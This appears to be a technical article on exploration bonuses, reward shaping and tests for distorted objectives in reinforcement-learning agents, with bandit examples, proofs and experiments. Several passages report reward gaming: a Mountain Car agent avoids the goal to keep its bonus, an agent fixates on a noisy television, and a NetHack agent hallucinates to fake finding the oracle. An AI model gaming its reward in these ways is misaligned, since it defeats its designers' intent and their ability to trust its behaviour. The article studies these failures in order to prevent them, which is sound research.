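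The theorem assumes that the agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance. It also assumes that the real environment offers no way to keep reward close to the maximum forever, since an agent that found one could safely stop exploring. Finally, there must be a definite plan that leads to destruction from a recognizable situation that keeps recurring, with a probability that doesn't shrink toward zero. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the conclusion is slightly weaker, because opportunities for destruction may continue as long as they become rare enough.

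Researchers have usually avoided the problem by assuming that every state can be reached from every other, so that any mistake can be undone. Cohen and colleagues object that this rules out the irreversible mistakes that a designer of safe agents should worry about. One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out.

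One reply is to drop the demand for asymptotic optimality and keep Bayes-optimality. AIXI, a theoretical agent that is Bayes-optimal under a prior over all computable environments, isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring when it judges the risk too high. Cohen and colleagues call this reasonable. The drawback is that the agent's behavior depends on its prior, so an agent that starts out wrongly believing something is dangerous may never test that belief.

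Another reply is to narrow the set of environments. The proof relies on worlds in which an action fails ten times and then brings an enormous reward on the eleventh attempt. A designer willing to exclude such worlds would not need an agent that tries everything forever, but would have to be right about what to exclude.

The word "incapacitated" is also questionable, because an agent that removed a single hazard and kept all its other abilities would fit the definition, and few people would call that a disaster. Cohen and colleagues accept that the word wouldn't suit a chess program, but argue that an advanced agent in the real world couldn't lose the means to destroy itself without losing much else. That seems plausible for a general-purpose agent, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The theorem also gives no date for the disaster, and an agent with an effective horizon of 100 rounds loses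 little from one in round 10,000.

Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative, an agent named Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. This guarantee requires a mentor that can be trusted not to do anything catastrophic, though the mentor needn't be an expert. Mentee may still miss opportunities that the mentor never tries.

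### When the world keeps changing

In all the bandit examples so far, a machine's success rate stayed constant, so an optimal player who left for the fixed payment never came back. If the success rate can change, old evidence goes out of date, and returning to the machine may be worthwhile.

Suppose the machine is either in a good state, where it always pays 1, or in a bad state, where it always pays 0. In each round it switches state with a fixed probability of at most 0.5, whether or not anyone plays it. The alternative still pays 0.55, and the player wants the highest average reward over a very long run. After a success, the player should keep playing as long as the machine is likely to stay good. After a failure, the player should take the 0.55 for a while and then try the machine again.

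| Chance of switching per round | Best time for the next check after a failure | Expected payoff of that check | Long-run average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | About 50 rounds later | 0.05 | 0.764 |
| 0.05 | 7 rounds later | 0.26 | 0.697 |
| 0.3 | 3 rounds later | 0.47 | 0.583 |
| 0.41 to 0.5 | Never | – | 0.550 |

When the machine rarely changes, each check gives up about 0.50 of expected reward, but the player keeps checking forever because a machine that has turned good will stay good for 1,000 rounds on average. When the chance of switching is close to one half, a success is too weak a predictor of the next round to make up for the reward lost by checking.

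Changing arms don't always require this kind of sacrifice. O'Flaherty (1989), in *Some results on two-armed bandits when both projects vary*, gives two conditions under which the myopic choice is still optimal even though the unchosen arm also changes. In the model of *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information*, the optimal plan is still to play the risky arm up to a certain point and then stop.

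If the player thinks a failing machine has a one in a thousand chance of switching in each round, then returning to it every 50 rounds, year after year, is what an expected-value maximizer should do. An observer could easily mistake such a player for an agent that values uncertainty for its own sake. The visits would be hard to explain any other way if the player were sure that the machine never changed.

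## When does a reward for uncertainty change what the agent is after?

The player who goes back to a failing machine every 50 rounds is maximizing expected reward, because it believes that machines can change. Other agents choose uncertain options even when nothing they learn could increase their reward. With one round left, an expected-value maximizer takes the fixed payment of 0.55 over the unknown machine, but at least five other kinds of agent would play the machine.

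| Agent | Value of the fixed payment | Value of the machine | Distorted part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex utility: squares each payoff | 0.303 | 0.500 | Objective |
| Liking for unknown odds: squares each possible success rate, averages, and takes the root | 0.550 | 0.577 | Objective |
| Standing information bonus: adds the expected information gain | 0.550 | 0.693 | Objective |
| Bonus for unpredictability: adds half the variance of the payoff | 0.550 | 0.625 | Objective |
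| Overoptimistic prior: starts as if it had already seen one success | 0.550 | 0.667 | Beliefs |

A utility function is convex if each extra unit of payoff adds more utility than the one before. An agent that squares each payoff dislikes the middling 0.55, but it values a fair coin and the machine equally because it doesn't care whether it knows the odds. An agent that squares its total over several rounds does prefer unknown odds. The average squared total is 1.5 for two flips of a fair coin and 1.67 for two plays of the machine, because a machine that has paid once is likely to pay again, which makes totals of 0 and 2 more common.

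Whether convex utility is a distortion depends on the unit of reward. A gambler who owes exactly 1 and gains nothing by paying part of the debt has good reason to prefer the machine to a sure 0.55. Money is then a poor measure of the gambler's reward, and an observer who relied on it alone would wrongly conclude that the objective was distorted.

An agent that likes unknown odds prefers the machine to a fair coin even for a single round, although its estimated chance of a payout is 0.5 for both. An information bonus also makes the agent favor the machine, but how strongly depends on how much it would learn from the next result. The bonus is "standing" if its weight never falls, even when the agent has no later choice in which to use the information. A bonus for unpredictability is the same for the machine and the coin.

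The optimist is different because it is an expected-value maximizer with the wrong prior. At γ = 0.9, it would turn down a payment of up to 0.800 to start on the machine, while an agent with the flat prior would turn down at most 0.703. The evidence it gets from playing tends to correct its mistake, but more evidence would not change what the other four agents care about. The optimist's prior also favors successes, so if the machine paid on failures instead, the optimist would value it at 1/3, while the agent that likes unknown odds would still value it at 0.577.

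### When a bonus makes up for an error

A distorted objective can improve an agent's choices if it offsets some other mistake. Lidayan and colleagues explain most of the bonuses designers use as corrections of this kind. A novelty bonus can supply the value of information that a certainty-equivalent agent leaves out. An agent that starts without knowing where rewards are may undervalue positions near a goal, and a bonus for getting closer corrects this. A penalty for surprise helps an agent that is too optimistic about dangerous places, such as a driverless car that doesn't yet know that erratic traffic causes accidents.

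The correction works only as long as the bonus tracks the error. Lidayan and colleagues imagine a driverless taxi that is penalized for encountering anything unpredictable, including advertisements. It would detour around Times Square, even though the advertisements there are harmless. In safe surroundings, an agent penalized for surprise may just stare at a wall.

### The noisy television

A common way to encourage exploration is to reward an agent for events it fails to predict. This can backfire when the environment contains pure noise. The standard example is a television that changes to a random channel whenever the agent presses a button. The agent can never learn to predict the next picture, so the bonus never runs out.

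Lidayan and colleagues built a small version with eight positions in a row. The agent starts at one end, and the only real reward is at the other. At two positions near the start, a "watch TV" action moves the agent at random to one of the two. The agent's prediction model learns the result of any other action after one observation, but it mispredicts the result of watching TV half the time. With a bonus of twice the prediction error, watching earns an average bonus of 1 per step indefinitely. Agents with a bonus at least this large reliably ended up watching TV and earned almost no real reward.

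The remedy is to reward only the uncertainty that observation can reduce. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study a bonus based on the expected information gain, which is

(entropy of the next result) − (average entropy it would have if the agent knew the unknown facts).

Entropy measures how unpredictable a result is. The first term includes epistemic uncertainty and outcome noise, and the second removes the noise. The table applies the formula to the unknown machine, using natural logarithms.

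| Results so far | Entropy of the next payoff | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 5 successes, 5 failures | 0.693 | 0.040 |
| 50 successes, 50 failures | 0.693 | 0.005 |
| Fair coin, known to be fair | 0.693 | 0 |

An agent that adds a tenth of the entropy to its reward values the fair coin at 0.569, so it would flip the coin forever rather than take the fixed payment of 0.55, losing 0.05 of expected reward each round. An agent that adds the full information gain also plays the machine at first. But after five successes and five failures, it values one more play at 0.540, so it takes the fixed payment if only one round remains.

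Other bonuses can also distract an agent. An agent rewarded for unfamiliar sights will stop watching a television that repeats a few pictures, but not one that keeps showing new channels. Even a bonus for information gain can distract an agent when there is a lot to learn that is irrelevant to reward.

### A test for harmless bonuses

Lidayan and colleagues give an exact condition for when a pseudo-reward, meaning any amount a designer adds to the real reward, is certain to be harmless. Let φ be a "potential", a function that gives every history h a number. When a step extends the history from h to h′, the pseudo-reward is

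γφ(h′) − φ(h).

They prove that a pseudo-reward preserves Bayes-optimal behavior in every problem if and only if it has this form. In 1999, Ng and colleagues proved the corresponding result for potentials that depend only on the physical state. A potential that depends on the agent's history can also reward the agent for what it has learned.

Suppose φ is 0 until the agent first tries the unknown machine and 0.1 from then on, with γ = 0.9. The first trial then earns a bonus of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.09. In every later round, whatever the agent does, the pseudo-reward is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.01. Discounted to the round of the first trial, these later penalties total −0.09. They cancel the bonus, so trying the machine brings no net gain beyond the real reward.

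The same cancellation happens for any potential. If φ₀, φ₁, φ₂ and so on are its values along a history, the discounted total of the pseudo-rewards is

(γφ₁ − φ₀) + γ(γφ₂ − φ₁) + γ²(γφ₃ − φ₂) + … = −φ₀.

Each later potential is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes to its first term, as long as discounting shrinks the later potentials toward zero. φ₀ is set before the agent makes any choices, so the pseudo-rewards shift the expected total of every plan by the same amount. The best plan stays the best, and a plan that falls short of it by 0.02 still falls short by 0.02.

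A potential can still help an agent that doesn't plan perfectly. An agent that looks only ten rounds ahead counts the 0.09 but only part of the later deduction that cancels it, so the first trial of the machine seems to bring an extra 0.035, which nudges the agent toward exploring. Lidayan and colleagues show that the potential can lower such an agent's reward over the k steps it plans for by at most 2γ^k times the potential's largest absolute value, or about 0.07 here.

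The test compares objectives under a given prior, so it can't detect an overoptimistic prior. An agent with mistaken beliefs and no bonus for uncertainty would pass.

### Why no other form is safe

The converse says that any other bonus leads to a wrong choice in at least one problem. The proof builds such a problem.

1. Take any bonus and define φ(h) as minus the total discounted bonus the agent would collect if, after history h, it repeated a single action forever and received no real reward.
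2. If the bonus doesn't have the required form, then at some step it differs from γφ(h′) − φ(h) by an amount Δ. Suppose Δ is positive.
3. Build a world with two opening actions. One is the step with the extra Δ. The other leads straight into the repeated action and has a real reward that is higher by Δ/2. After either opening, the agent can only repeat the same action for no real reward.
4. Without the bonus, the second opening is better by Δ/2. With it, the first is better by Δ/2, because everything else in the bonus cancels.

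If Δ is negative, the choice in the same world reverses in the other direction. The agent in this world has nothing to learn, so the proof doesn't depend on exploration being difficult. A bonus of 0.1 for the unknown machine also reverses the choice in the last round of the running example.

A bonus that fails the test may still be harmless in a particular problem. The same bonus of 0.1, for example, changed nothing when the agent started the two-round game. But a designer who uses such a bonus has to check each problem separately, whereas a potential-based bonus is safe in all of them.

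### An experiment with two-armed bandits

Lidayan and colleagues tried the test on a neural network that learns to play bandits. Each game lasts ten pulls and has two arms, in random order, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1. The network observes the last arm it pulled, the payoff and the number of pulls left. Training adjusts the network over many games to raise its total reward.

Early in training, the network switched arms too often. To discourage this, Lidayan and colleagues counted how many times the player had pulled whichever arm paid out first. In one version, this count was the potential, and its final value was zero so that the sum still telescoped by the tenth pull. In another, the training program received the count itself as a bonus.

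The network stopped over-exploring sooner with the potential as its bonus than with no bonus, and it still learned the optimal strategy. With the plain count as its bonus, it learned to stay with the first arm that gave a reward, whatever happened next, and never became optimal. The bad arm is sometimes the first to give a reward, and the bonus then favors staying with it. Before discounting, the count can add up to 55 over ten pulls, while the real reward can't exceed 10. This bonus made the network explore too little, so a bad bonus can distort an objective away from uncertainty as well as toward it.

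### A weaker guarantee for policies

The theorem applies to complete strategies for learning, like those of the bandit player. Most programs instead learn a policy, a fixed rule for acting in one environment, which they improve over many episodes. The sum of pseudo-rewards over an episode of N steps includes an extra term, γ^N times the final potential, which the agent's actions can affect. If the potential were the current prediction error, for example, an agent could collect a bonus in every episode by ending it in front of the television.

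Lidayan and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for potentials that have a fixed upper limit and never decrease during training. For any small ε, such a potential can rise by ε or more only finitely many times. After the last such rise, if the program settles on a policy, the extra term can give that policy an advantage of at most ε. A policy that maximizes reward plus bonus then falls less than ε short of the best real reward. The theorem doesn't establish when the last such rise happens, and it assumes episodes of equal length or a correction for those that end early.

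They tested this with 100 levers, one of which pays 10 while the rest pay nothing. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried, and γ is 0.9. If the agent has tried k levers, pulling a new one gives a pseudo-reward of 0.9 − 0.1k and pulling an old one gives −0.1k, so new levers have an advantage until none are left. Over 32 runs, agents with this potential tried more levers on average than agents that explored only by occasional random pulls, and they still learned to pull the right lever every time.

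A second group of agents received a bonus of ten times the entropy of their last ten pulls. They kept alternating between the good lever and others, so they earned less real reward. An agent that cycled through ten levers, including the good one, would collect about 24 per step, 23 of it from the bonus (using natural logarithms). Always pulling the good lever gives 10 per step. The entropy bonus never runs out, because the agent can keep earning it by varying its pulls.

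The third experiment used Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must back up one side of a valley to gain enough speed to reach a flag on the other. The reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the flag or 200 steps have passed. Lidayan and colleagues compared three ways of rewarding distance from the bottom of the valley, running each one ten times.

| Form of the bonus | Result |
|---|---|
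| Distance from the bottom at each step | Went farther early on, then learned to avoid the flag |
| Current distance as a potential | Preserved the best policy but didn't speed up learning |
| Farthest distance so far as a potential (smoothed) | Reached the flag sooner than without a bonus |

The first bonus was four times the car's distance from the bottom, so it outweighed the penalty for a step whenever that distance was more than 0.25. The car did better by staying out on the slopes than by ending the episode at the flag. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the second version didn't help because the car lost its bonus each time it rolled back, which it had to do to gain speed. The third version rewarded the car for learning how to get higher, and the car lost none of that reward when it rolled down.

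They also fixed the television bonus by splitting it into two potentials. One rewards unfamiliar positions, according to a fixed model. The other is the best accuracy the agent's prediction model has reached so far on a fixed set of moves, so it stops rising when watching no longer improves the predictions. The agent then found the reward at the far end sooner than with no bonus.

### Taking the bonus back

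When episodes have limited length, an alternative is to give the bonus as usual and subtract it at the end. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows that this preserves the best policies as long as each bonus doesn't depend on future actions. For a bonus of F received k steps before the last step, F/γ^k is subtracted from the final reward, so the bonus and the subtraction always cancel after discounting.

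They tested the method on a grid where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent received a bonus of α for its first visit to a position in an episode, α/2 for its second, and so on. The visit counts restarted with every episode, so the bonus did not fade over training. The table gives the average number of steps per episode at the end of training, where fewer is better.

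| Method | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | 634.8 | 634.8 |
| Ordinary bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| Bonus with a final charge | 37.1 | 635.9 | 634.7 |
| Same, centered on its average | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |

In the two harder settings, agents without a bonus almost never reached the goal. Agents with the ordinary bonus reached it, but by longer routes, because wandering earned them extra reward. The centered version subtracts the average bonus at each step, which avoids one large deduction at the end of the episode. Agents with the centered bonus took the shortest routes in both settings.

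A guarantee that a method preserves the best policy doesn't ensure that an agent will learn that policy. The method in the third row has the same guarantee as the centered one, but its agents didn't find the best policy in the harder settings. Forbes and colleagues suggest that the large final penalty can teach an agent that places it reaches late in an episode are bad, and in a task like this one, the goal is one of those places.

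### Bonuses that fade

A simpler defense of an exploration bonus is that it doesn't have to be potential-based if the designer lowers its weight to zero on a schedule. Forbes and colleagues point out that this works by removing the bonus from part of training, so the designer has to decide how much of its help to give up. Lowering the weight only until bad behavior stops offers no general guarantee.

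A bonus for information gain doesn't need a schedule to phase it out. Caron and colleagues prove that the bonus goes to zero as data accumulates, provided that the agent's beliefs converge to the truth. The value of each policy with the bonus then converges to its value without the bonus. They also show that a bonus for prediction error has no such guarantee in a noisy world.

They tested this in a version of Mountain Car with random noise that was either constant or varied with the car's speed and position. As random driving supplied more data, the expected information gain fell toward zero with both kinds of noise, while prediction error and entropy leveled off well above zero. In a second test, agents planned ahead using a learned model of the car. Within 1,000 steps, those with the information bonus solved the task in 17 of 20 runs with constant noise and 18 of 20 with varying noise,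 compared with 10 and 8 runs for those with an entropy bonus. With constant noise, agents that received the same information bonus but didn't plan ahead never reached the flag in that time, so a good bonus isn't enough by itself.

The bonus fades more slowly when the world is harder to learn. For smooth dynamics and one common statistical model, Caron and colleagues derive a rate of n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of observations, d is the number of input dimensions and α measures smoothness. When d = 3, a tenfold drop in the bonus takes 100,000 times as much data if α = 1 and 1,000 times as much if α = 3.

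A fading bonus can also do harm before it fades. Discounted information gain is not potential-based, because the agent gets a bonus for learning something and no later deduction cancels it. Such a bonus can still lead the agent to play the unknown machine in the last round, or the caterpillar to try a bush that could never be better than its weed. If a trial can destroy the agent, it doesn't matter that the bonus would have faded later.

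With γ = 1, a bonus equal to the drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs has the right form, as Lidayan and colleagues note. But a game without discounting has to end for the total reward to stay finite, and the agent then keeps the bonus for whatever it has learned. To prevent this, the designer must set the final potential to zero or subtract the bonus at the end.

A fading bonus therefore does not harm an agent's final behavior if the amount to learn is limited, mistakes are reversible, and the agent keeps learning after the bonus ends. The first condition fails for the agent that faces a hundred new machines for one round each, because the bonus returns in full with every machine. A persistent bonus does lasting damage wherever it exceeds the difference in real value between two options. In the last round, a bonus of 0.03 for the unknown machine would not change the agent's choice,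 but a bonus of 0.06 would change it every time.

### Does a training bonus become the agent's goal?

A designer may object that none of this matters after training, when the agent no longer gets a bonus. The bandit experiment partly supports this. The training program received the pseudo-reward, but the player never observed it. With the potential-based version, the finished player behaved just as if real reward were its only objective.

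The plain count also went only to the training program, but it produced a player that stuck with the first winner. That player would keep doing this after training, even with the bonus switched off, because the habit is part of the strategy it learned.

A bonus need not become the trained agent's goal, for several reasons. Training reinforces behavior that earned more, and a potential-based bonus gives no complete strategy an advantage over another. If the bonus fades, later training reinforces only behavior that earns real reward, and this can undo habits the bonus created as long as the agent keeps trying alternatives. Where exploring increases real reward, the bonus and the real reward reinforce the same actions, so an agent that learned to explore with the help of a bonus may still be exploring for the sake of real reward.

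These arguments cover the agent's behavior on the kind of problem it trained on. Two agents can behave identically on those problems but differently on others, for instance if one explores because it expects to use what it learns and the other explores out of habit. The experiments by Lidayan, Forbes and their colleagues don't distinguish these cases, because they test the agents on the tasks used in training.

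A bonus can also change an agent's behavior without becoming its goal. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play the dungeon game NetHack with a bonus based on a language model's preferences among the game's messages. The language model tended to favor signs of progress, such as an opening door, so this was not strictly a bonus for uncertainty. In one task, the agent was also rewarded for finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. It earned this reward about 30 percent of the time, although it almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a certain monster and eat the corpse, which made it hallucinate, and then to wait near another monster until that one looked like the oracle.

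The trick earned the task reward, not the bonus, but agents trained on the task reward alone never found it. Klissarov and colleagues conclude that the bonus gave the agent new abilities, which it then used to exploit a flaw in the task reward. When they reworded the language model's instructions without changing the meaning much, the resulting agent went down into the dungeon to look for the real oracle.

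## Which choices would tell the two kinds of agent apart?

An expected-value maximizer gives up reward to explore only if it has something to learn, can use what it learns in a later choice, and can't learn the same thing by giving up less reward. An agent with a distorted objective may explore even when one of these conditions is missing. A tester can therefore remove one condition at a time and see whether the agent still gives up reward to try the unknown machine.

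To measure how much the agent gives up, the tester offers it a choice between a fresh machine and a fixed payment, and varies the payment to find where the agent switches. For an optimal player with a flat prior, this indifference payment is the machine's Gittins index, which is 1/2 with one round left, 5/9 with two and 13/22 with three.

### Changing the number of choices left

Suppose an agent gets a constant bonus b each time it chooses the machine. If it plans ahead, it acts like an undistorted agent whose fixed payment is b lower, so its indifference payment is b higher at every horizon. If it is short-sighted and compares only immediate payoffs plus the bonus, its indifference payment is 1/2 + b however many rounds remain. The table uses b = 1/18 and adds three of the distortions from the last section.

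| Agent | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds | Growth from one to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.591 | 0.091 |
| Plans ahead, constant bonus | 0.556 | 0.611 | 0.646 | 0.091 |
| Short-sighted, constant bonus | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0 |
| Short-sighted, no bonus | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Plans ahead, adds expected information gain | 0.693 | 0.730 | 0.752 | 0.059 |
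| Plans ahead, squares each payoff | 0.707 | 0.745 | 0.769 | 0.062 |
| Plans ahead, overoptimistic prior | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.723 | 0.056 |

The short-sighted agent with the bonus has the same indifference payment as the optimal player when two rounds are left, so both make the same first choice in a two-round game, whatever payment the tester offers. With one round left, the short-sighted agent turns down some payments that the optimal player would accept, and with three left, it accepts some that the optimal player would turn down.

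The tester can tell the first four agents apart with two offers: a payment of 0.53 with one round left and a payment of 0.57 with three left. The optimal player takes the payment with one round left and plays the machine with three left, while the short-sighted agent with the bonus does the opposite. The agent that plans ahead and has the bonus plays the machine both times, and the short-sighted agent without a bonus takes the payment both times. The tester would miss a bonus smaller than 0.03 with these offers, and would have to offer a payment closer to 0.50 in the last round to detect it.

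With one round left, nothing the agent learns can help it, so any excess of its indifference payment over 1/2 measures its standing taste for the machine. How much the payment grows with the horizon measures how far ahead the agent plans to use what it learns. A measurement at a single longer horizon gives only the sum of these two effects. If the tester finds an indifference payment of 13/22 with three rounds left, the agent may be optimal, short-sighted with a bonus of 1/11, or looking just one round ahead with a bonus of about 0.035. Measuring more precisely at the same horizon wouldn't help, because all three agents have the same indifference payment there.

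The separation is exact only when the bonus is constant. The agent that adds expected information gain plans perfectly, but its indifference payment grows by 0.059 instead of the optimal 0.091 because its bonus shrinks as it learns. Smaller growth therefore doesn't prove that an agent fails to plan. A high last-round payment also doesn't show which distortion the agent has, or even whether the distortion is in its objective or its beliefs.

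A long game also becomes a short one as the rounds run out. After a failure in the two-round game, the short-sighted agent with the bonus values another try at 0.389, so it stays whenever the payment for leaving is between 0.333 and 0.389. An optimal player would leave. But later choices are often hard to interpret, because players return to options that have done well. They end up knowing most about the options they rate highest, so a tester can't easily separate the effect of knowledge from that of expected reward.

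The Horizon Task, a gambling game that psychologists use to study exploration, avoids this problem by dictating the first few choices. In *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, Warren, Wilson and colleagues (2017) used a version with two options and four instructed choices. Players saw either two results from each option, or three from one and one from the other, and then had one, six or eleven free choices. Warren and colleagues analyzed only the first free choice. They used the player's indifference point in one-choice games as a baseline measure of the player's general liking or dislike of unknown odds, and subtracted it from the indifference point in longer games.

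A tester who doesn't vary the horizon has no such baseline. *Learning the value of information and reward over time* (Cogliati Dezza, Yu and colleagues, 2017) used three decks of cards, which players had seen zero, two or four times before they could choose freely. The players didn't know how many free choices they would get. Cogliati Dezza and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the unseen deck might then reflect a preference for uncertainty itself, so they checked whether players also favored the deck seen twice over the one seen four times, as such a preference would predict. This check would miss a preference for complete novelty, which only the unseen deck offers.

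### Breaking the link between choosing and learning

An agent that chooses the unknown machine more often in longer games can also mislead the tester. It might be following a crude rule such as "gamble more in long games" without considering what it will learn. To detect this, the tester can keep the number of rounds the same and vary whether the agent has to choose the machine to learn about it.

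One way to tell the agents apart is to bring back the screen that shows what the machine would have paid in each round. The optimal player's indifference payment in the three-round game then falls from 13/22 to 1/2. In *Neural responses in macaque prefrontal cortex are linked to strategic exploration*, Jahn, Grohn and colleagues (2023) varied both this feedback and the horizon. Their monkeys made either one choice or four, and saw the outcome of either the chosen option alone or both options. Exploring is worth giving up some immediate reward only in the four-choice games without the extra feedback.

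In the running example, an optimal player's premium is 0.091 in the three-round game without the screen, and zero in the three-round game with the screen and in both one-round games. A constant bonus adds b to the premium in all four cases. The rule "gamble more in long games" raises the premium by the same amount in both three-round games. The tester should therefore measure how much the premium grows from one round to three without the screen, then subtract its growth with the screen. The difference is 0.091 for an optimal player and zero for an agent that follows the rule.

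Hiding the machine's results until the game is over also makes them useless to the player, so an optimal player's indifference payment again falls to 1/2. An agent that simply likes to find things out would still pay extra, because it eventually learns the results. The tester can remove that reason too by never revealing the results and by adding the winnings to a larger sum so that the total doesn't give the results away. An agent that still pays extra must have some reason other than wanting to know.

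The tester can also charge for information. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) ran a lottery that paid 20 cents or nothing with equal probability. The player chose between a set of five cards that revealed the outcome early and a set that meant nothing, then watched the cards turn over while waiting for the result. Neither set affected the odds. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the player paid only after winning, so the highest price lowered the expected payoff from 10 cents to 7.5.

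Expected-value maximizers would refuse the informative cards if choosing them meant giving up any reward. They would be indifferent if it meant giving up none, so a player who always chose the cards in that case would not have shown a willingness to sacrifice reward. *Competing cognitive pressures on human exploration* also describes choices, such as browsing restaurant reviews, where people give up almost nothing by looking. Such choices can show what someone wants to know, but not how much reward they would give up to know it.

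Bennett and colleagues note that one economic theory, the Kreps–Porteus model, allows for a preference for learning an outcome early. Someone with this preference may be perfectly consistent in what they pay, but their objective is still distorted in the sense used here.

The price an agent will pay for information it can use gives another version of the horizon test. Suppose the fixed payment is 0.55 and the tester sells the result of one trial of the machine before play begins. An optimal player would pay nothing if no choices followed, up to 0.058 if one followed and up to 0.117 if two followed. An agent that also valued the result at 0.03 for its own sake would pay up to 0.030, 0.088 and 0.147 in the same three cases.

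### Separating unknown odds from risk and noise

An agent that picks the machine in the last round may like unknown odds, or it may just like gambling. To find out which, the tester can replace the machine with a coin the agent knows to be fair. An optimal player's indifference payment for the coin is 1/2 at every horizon. The indifference payment would drop to 1/2 for an agent with a bonus for unknown odds or for information, but it would stay at 0.707 for the agent that squares each payoff and at 0.625 for the agent that adds half the variance of the payoff.

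The opposite test makes the payoffs noisier without adding anything to learn. Suppose a light on the machine shows whether each trial succeeded, and after a success a fair coin decides whether the machine pays 2 or nothing. The expected payoff and the information from each trial are the same as before, so an optimal player doesn't change its choices. But the agent that likes variance now switches at 0.875 in the last round, and the agent that squares payoffs switches at 1.

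The light is needed because noise can also hide information. If the tester covered the light, a payoff of zero could mean either a failed trial or a lost coin flip. The optimal player's indifference payment with two rounds left would then fall from 0.556 to 0.533. A tester who overlooked this might conclude that the player disliked noise.

*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test of this kind. Players moved among 61 images, looking for any of three goals worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and had to reach a goal five times. Fifty of the images formed a region with no rewards, where two of the three actions took the player to another of the fifty at random. As with the noisy television, artificial agents seeking information gain eventually lose interest in such a region, while those seeking surprise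 or novelty keep returning.

An optimal player might also search the random region for a while if it hoped to find a better goal there. Modirshanechi and colleagues addressed this by randomly assigning the value of the one goal that players were almost certain to find. Players whose goal was worth 4 francs knew that no other goal paid more, so they had no monetary reason to keep searching after they found it.

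### Predictions for each test

The agents in the table all plan ahead. Every row except the one about price gives the indifference payment for the machine or for whatever replaces it. A taste for unknown odds is a constant bonus b here, and "risk or noise" covers both the agent that squares payoffs and the agent that adds half the variance.

| Test | Bayes-optimal | Likes unknown odds | Likes learning | Likes risk or noise | Overoptimistic prior |
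|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round left | 1/2 | 1/2 + b | Above 1/2 | Above 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Three rounds instead of one | Rises by 0.091 | Rises by 0.091 | Rises by less | Rises by less | Rises by less |
| Three rounds, results hidden until the end | 1/2 | 1/2 + b | Above 1/2 | Above 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Three rounds, results never shown | 1/2 | 1/2 + b | 1/2 | Above 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Three rounds, same results free on a screen | 1/2 | 1/2 + b | 1/2 | Above 1/2 | 2/3 |
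| Price it would pay for a result it can't use | 0 | 0 | Above 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin instead of the machine | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Above 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Noise added, success still visible | No change | No change | No change | Rises | No change |
| One round, machine pays on failures instead | 1/2 | 1/2 + b | Above 1/2 | Above 1/2 | 1/3 |

No single row of the table separates all five agents. The one-round test detects every distortion listed but doesn't show which one is present. The coin then identifies a taste for risk or noise, the screen identifies a taste for learning, and paying on failures identifies the optimist.

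### Other explanations a designer must remove

These predictions hold only if the agent sees the game as the tester describes it and values the payoffs in the tester's units.

**Risk attitude.** An agent whose utility is the square root of each payoff has indifference payments of 0.250, 0.309 and 0.349. It plans ahead and doesn't dislike unknown odds in themselves, but a tester who assumed that it valued money linearly would think it avoided uncertainty. The tester could instead offer tickets for a single prize instead of money. An agent that cares only about its chance of winning the prize values every ticket equally, whatever its attitude to money. The tester could also compare the machine with the fair coin over one round, because the curve of the utility function affects both in the same way.

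**Disbelief in the stated horizon.** Suppose the tester announces one round, but the agent thinks there is a probability w of a second round with the same machine. Its indifference payment is then

(1/2 + w/3) / (1 + w/2).

With w = 1/2 this is 0.533, so the agent seems to have a standing bonus of 0.033 even though it only doubts what it was told. If the tester announces two rounds and the agent thinks the second has a 50 percent chance of happening, the result is also 0.533, but the agent seems to plan too little. The tester can reduce such doubts by showing how many choices remain and letting the agent practice on games that last as long as announced. Warren and colleagues displayed an empty box for each remaining choice.

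The same formula applies if w is a discount factor, so an impatient agent shows less growth even when it perfectly maximizes its discounted reward. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* reports a link of this kind in people, which suggests measuring patience separately. w can also be the chance that the agent will use the result properly, so an agent that expects to forget or ignore half of what it learns has less reason to explore.

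Imperfect learning complicates the free screen as well. *Individual differences in strategic exploration may reflect rational consideration of learning* (Nussenbaum and Daw, 2024) reports an experiment in which people played short and long games with free feedback. Players may learn more from outcomes they receive than from outcomes they are only shown, as Nussenbaum and Daw point out, so they used players' later choices to estimate how much they learned from each kind of feedback. If an agent takes in only half the results on the screen, it still learns more by playing the machine, and its two-round indifference payment is 0.533 instead of 1/2. Nussenbaum and Daw also mention that players may take more risks when they know they have more chances, or may just use the length of the game as a cue.

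A one-round game removes the future value of exploring only if the agent can't use what it learns after the game. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *Exploratory choice reflects the future value of information*, found that people explore more when they expect to encounter the same prospect more often. An agent that expects to see a machine again after the experiment therefore has a longer horizon than the tester intended.

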